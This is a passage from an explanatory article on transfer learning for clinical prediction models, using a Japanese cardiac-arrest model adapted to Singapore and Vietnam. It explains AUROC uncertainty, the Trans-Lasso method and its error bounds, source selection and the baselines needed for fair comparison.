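With five recoveries among a hundred test patients, random guessing would score an AUROC of 0.467 or lower about 40% of the time. The Japanese model's score is therefore weak evidence that it ranked Vietnamese patients in the wrong order, which is what an AUROC below 0.5 would normally mean. The interval also reaches 0.785, so the model may have ranked them fairly well. The interval that Yang and colleagues reported for the UK COVID-19 model in Ho Chi Minh City was a twelfth as wide.

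The evidence that the adapted model works is better, because its whole interval lies above 0.5. The size of the improvement is much less certain. If the two scores were independent, the difference of 0.34 would have a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.70. The scores probably came from the same patients, which can narrow this interval, and the preprint describes the improvement as significant. But with only a handful of recoveries, a different sample could easily have given a very different figure.

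### Good ranking with the wrong probabilities

The Japanese model needed little adaptation to rank patients in Singapore, but its probabilities may still have been wrong there. *Comparing outcomes of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest patients with initial shockable rhythm* examined patients in Osaka and Singapore whose heart rhythm could respond to an electric shock. Among those whose circulation returned before they reached hospital, 70% recovered well in Osaka and 57% in Singapore. Among the rest, the figures were 10% and 2.8%.

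The researchers then trained a model on data from Osaka and used it to calculate how many recoveries to expect in Singapore given the patients' characteristics. Singapore did slightly better than expected in the first group and worse in the second. One possible reason is access to extracorporeal resuscitation, in which a machine outside the body oxygenates and pumps the blood. *Outcome assessment for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest patients in Singapore and Japan* says that care before hospital was comparable in the two places but that use of this treatment was very different. If the model's inputs don't include the treatment, the resulting difference in outcomes is concept shift.

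This concept shift hardly worsens the ranking. A model that uses only whether circulation returned before hospital has an AUROC, calculated from the published counts, of 0.82 in Osaka and 0.87 in Singapore. But a model that predicted Osaka's 10% for the second group would overstate their chances in Singapore more than threefold.

### Changing only a few coefficients

Neither the preprint's abstract nor the press release names the transfer method. One plausible candidate is Trans-Lasso, which was designed for targets with few records and introduced in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (Li, Cai and Li, 2020). The cardiac arrest study's senior author, Liu Nan, also co-wrote *Bridging Data Gaps in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review that lists Trans-Lasso as usable even without the source records.

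Trans-Lasso assumes that most coefficients are nearly the same in both regions and only a few differ much. It has two steps. With n_S source records, n_T target records and p inputs, the first step fits one set of coefficients w to all the records by minimising

Σ(y − x·w)² / (2(n_S + n_T)) + λ₁ Σ|wⱼ|.

The second step holds w fixed and uses only the target records to fit a correction δ, by minimising

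Σ(y − x·(w + δ))² / (2n_T) + λ₂ Σ|δⱼ|.

The target model's coefficients are w + δ. The absolute-value penalty (the lasso) sets a correction to exactly zero unless the target data support it strongly enough. The ridge penalty used in the food example would instead change every coefficient at least slightly.

In theory, λ₁ should be proportional to √(log p/(n_S + n_T)) and λ₂ to √(log p/n_T). If both had the same constant, λ₂ would be about 14 times as large as λ₁ for Japan and Vietnam.

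For yes-or-no outcomes, *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Tian and Feng, 2021) replaces each squared error with the logistic regression loss, log(1 + exp(x·w)) − y(x·w). When only a published model is available, its coefficients can replace w. Tian and Feng also describe an earlier version by Hamsa Bastani, which fits the first step to a single large source alone.

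Analysts usually leave the intercept out of the penalty so that a few local labels can correct the overall level of risk. Changing the intercept alone can't change the AUROC. If adaptation really raised the Vietnamese AUROC from 0.467 to 0.807, it must have changed the weights on the inputs.

### An example with four inputs

Suppose a model predicts a recovery score from four inputs that are on the same scale and uncorrelated in the target records. The second step then treats each coefficient like the single average in the food example. If the gap between the local estimate and the source coefficient is smaller than λ₂, the step uses the source coefficient. If the gap is larger, the step shrinks it by λ₂. Here λ₂ is 3, and all the figures are invented.

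| Input | Japan | Local estimate | Gap | Correction | Adapted | True value in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −6 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Delay before treatment | −8 | −10 | −2 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Shockable rhythm | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Circulation back before hospital | 20 | 9 | −11 | −8 | 12 | 10 |

The squared errors of the four coefficients add up to 100 for the Japanese model, 13.5 for the local estimates and 4 for the adapted model. The penalty removes the first three gaps, which are only sampling noise. It also shrinks the last correction too much, so that coefficient ends at 12.

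Moving all four coefficients by the same fraction of their gaps, as ridge shrinkage would here, gives a larger error. The best fraction, 82%, still leaves an error of 9.4, because a fraction large enough to correct the last coefficient also adds most of the noise from the other three.

### What determines the error

Li, Cai and Li prove that, under their conditions, the squared error of the coefficients is at most of the order of

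s log p / (n_S + n_T) + min(s log p / n_T, h√(log p / n_T), h²).

Here s is the number of inputs that matter in the target, and h is an upper bound on the sum of the absolute differences between a source's coefficients and the target's. The first term is the error from estimating the shared coefficients with all the records. The log p comes from not knowing in advance which of the p inputs matter.

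The second term is the error due to differences between the regions, and it equals the smallest of three quantities. The first quantity, s log p/n_T, is the error of a target-only model. The second is the error from estimating corrections to the source coefficients with target labels, and the third, h², is the error from leaving those coefficients as they are. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

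With 20 inputs, ten of which matter, and the Japanese and Vietnamese sample sizes, the first term is about 0.0006 and the target-only error is about 0.12. If h is 0.5, the middle quantity is the smallest, at about 0.06, so transfer roughly halves the error. Doubling the number of Japanese patients would then reduce the total by less than 1%. If h is above about 1.1, transfer offers no gain, and if it is below about 0.11, the source coefficients are best used unchanged. These cutoffs are rough because the formula omits constant factors.

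The Vietnamese sample is less informative than its size suggests because recoveries are rare. In logistic regression, the information in each record is roughly proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of the outcome. If 5% of patients recover well, 243 patients provide about as much information as 46 patients would if half of them recovered well.

### When the two steps fail

Trans-Lasso handles many small differences less well than one large one. Suppose all four coefficients in the example truly differ by 2.5, and sampling noise of the same size as before happens to leave every measured gap below 3. Trans-Lasso then makes no corrections and has a squared error of 25, while the local estimates still have a squared error of 13.5.

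When inputs are correlated differently in different sources, pooling can also spread an error in one coefficient to others. Suppose two sources are equally large and the target is too small to affect the pooled fit. The first source has the target's coefficients and two uncorrelated inputs. In the second, the inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and the first coefficient is 4 too high. Pooling makes the first coefficient 1.6 too high and the second about 1 too high, although both sources match the target on the second. If the correlations were the same in both sources, the errors would be 2 and 0, which a sparse correction can repair more easily.

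Feng and Tian point out that the error after pooling is not generally guaranteed to be sparse. This matters less when one source dominates, as Japan does, because the pooled coefficients are almost the same as that source's.

A source may also be too different from the target to help. Li, Cai and Li simulated 150 target records and 20 sources of 100 records each, with 500 inputs per record. The useful sources differed from the target in at most 12 coefficients and the others in 50. When few sources were useful, running the two steps on all 20 gave larger errors than a lasso fitted to the target alone. Tian and Feng prove an error bound for the two steps in logistic regression that also keeps growing with h, even past the target-only error.

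### Finding out which sources help

Trans-Lasso therefore includes a way to choose among sources. It uses about half of the target records to score how close each source is to the target. For every input, it compares the average product of input and outcome in the source with that in the target, then adds up the squares of the largest gaps. It fits a model with no sources, one with the closest source, one with the closest two, and so on. It then uses the other half of the target records to weight these models in a final average.

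Because the target-only model is always among the candidates, a bad source can add only limited error, on the order of log K/n_T for K sources. In the simulations, the method usually did about as well as one given a list of the useful sources. It did worse when the useful sources differed in 12 coefficients, because its scores no longer reliably distinguished them from the others.

Li, Cai and Li also tested Trans-Lasso on real data, predicting the activity of one gene in various brain tissues from 1,079 other genes. Each target tissue had 126 to 237 samples, and the other tissues supplied an average of nearly 15,000 per target. Trans-Lasso had the lowest prediction error in every target tissue, on average 17% below that of the target-only lasso. Using all the other tissues without selection was sometimes worse than using none, for example in the frontal cortex.

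Tian and Feng select sources by a more direct test. They divide the target records into thirds, pool two thirds with one source, and measure the loss on the remaining third. After doing this for each third, they compare the average loss with that of a target-only lasso. They accept the source if the average loss is higher by no more than

C × max(σ, 0.01),

where σ is the standard deviation of the three target-only losses and C is a constant. With enough data, and under further conditions, this test identifies the useful sources with high probability.

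In a sample like the Vietnamese one, each third would have 81 patients. If ten of the 243 recovered well, each third would have three or four of them. The three losses could then differ widely by chance, which would raise σ and make it easier for a bad source to pass the test.

### Newer versions

Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Estimation and Dataset Selection for Transfer Learning in High Dimensions*, combine selection and fitting in one step. They fit a separate set of coefficients for every region and add a penalty on each source's distance from the target,

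min(Σ|δⱼ|, τ).

Once the distance exceeds τ, the penalty stops growing and the source no longer influences the target's coefficients. The regions need to share only coefficients during fitting, so hospitals can keep their records private. The paper also shows that a stronger penalty on the pooled fit can preserve its error guarantee when inputs are correlated differently across regions, provided the coefficients differ only slightly.

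Registries don't always record the same inputs. Li, Li and colleagues note that some PAROS variables, such as defibrillation by bystanders, are more often available in Japan and South Korea than in Thailand or Malaysia. *Cross-Semantic Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Jiang, Jiang and Jin, 2025) compares each target coefficient with every source coefficient, so that information can transfer between different inputs. The coefficient for waist-to-hip ratio in one country might then help estimate the coefficient for body mass index in another. But with many inputs, some coefficients will be similar by coincidence, and a coefficient's size also depends on the units of its input.

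*Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression* (Lim and Kolar, 2026) compares two estimators for predicting several outcomes at once. One averages the coefficients fitted in all regions, and the other corrects that average with target data. If one source's coefficient is 2 too high and another's is 2 too low, the errors cancel in the average, and a correction only adds noise. If both are too high, the average is also too high, and correcting it is worth the added noise. Coefficients from rich countries could easily all be off in the same direction if those countries offer a treatment the target lacks.

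Both the simulations and the analysis of human cells include cases where borrowing from the sources was worse than ignoring them. A proposed further step restricts the answer to a range based on the target data and, under additional conditions, keeps the error from exceeding the rate for target data alone.

### The comparison with local data alone

The preprint's abstract compares the adapted models only with the unchanged Japanese model, so it doesn't show whether the Japanese data helped. In the COVID-19 study, most or all of the improvement came from local labels. Singapore's 15,916 patients may well be enough for a good local model. Vietnam had only a handful of recoveries, so a model trained only there would probably be unstable, and transfer could help more.

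Health studies often make some comparison of this kind. Li, Li and colleagues reviewed 86 studies that used transfer learning on structured medical or biological data, and 71 of them included a model without transfer. That model could be the unadapted source model, so fewer than 71 may have had a target-only baseline. They advise comparing the transferred model with a target-only model in particular, and treating a worse result as a sign of a problem with the method or the source. Only two of the studies reused a model from outside research without its data, although this is often the only option in places with few resources.

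An even simpler baseline for cardiac arrest is whether circulation returned before the patient reached hospital. Among the Singaporean patients with a shockable rhythm, this alone gave an AUROC of 0.87. If it did nearly as well among the Vietnamese patients, it would match the adapted model's 0.807 without any training. A fair test would compare the adapted model with this rule and with a small local regression, using cross-validation so that each patient who recovered is tested exactly once.
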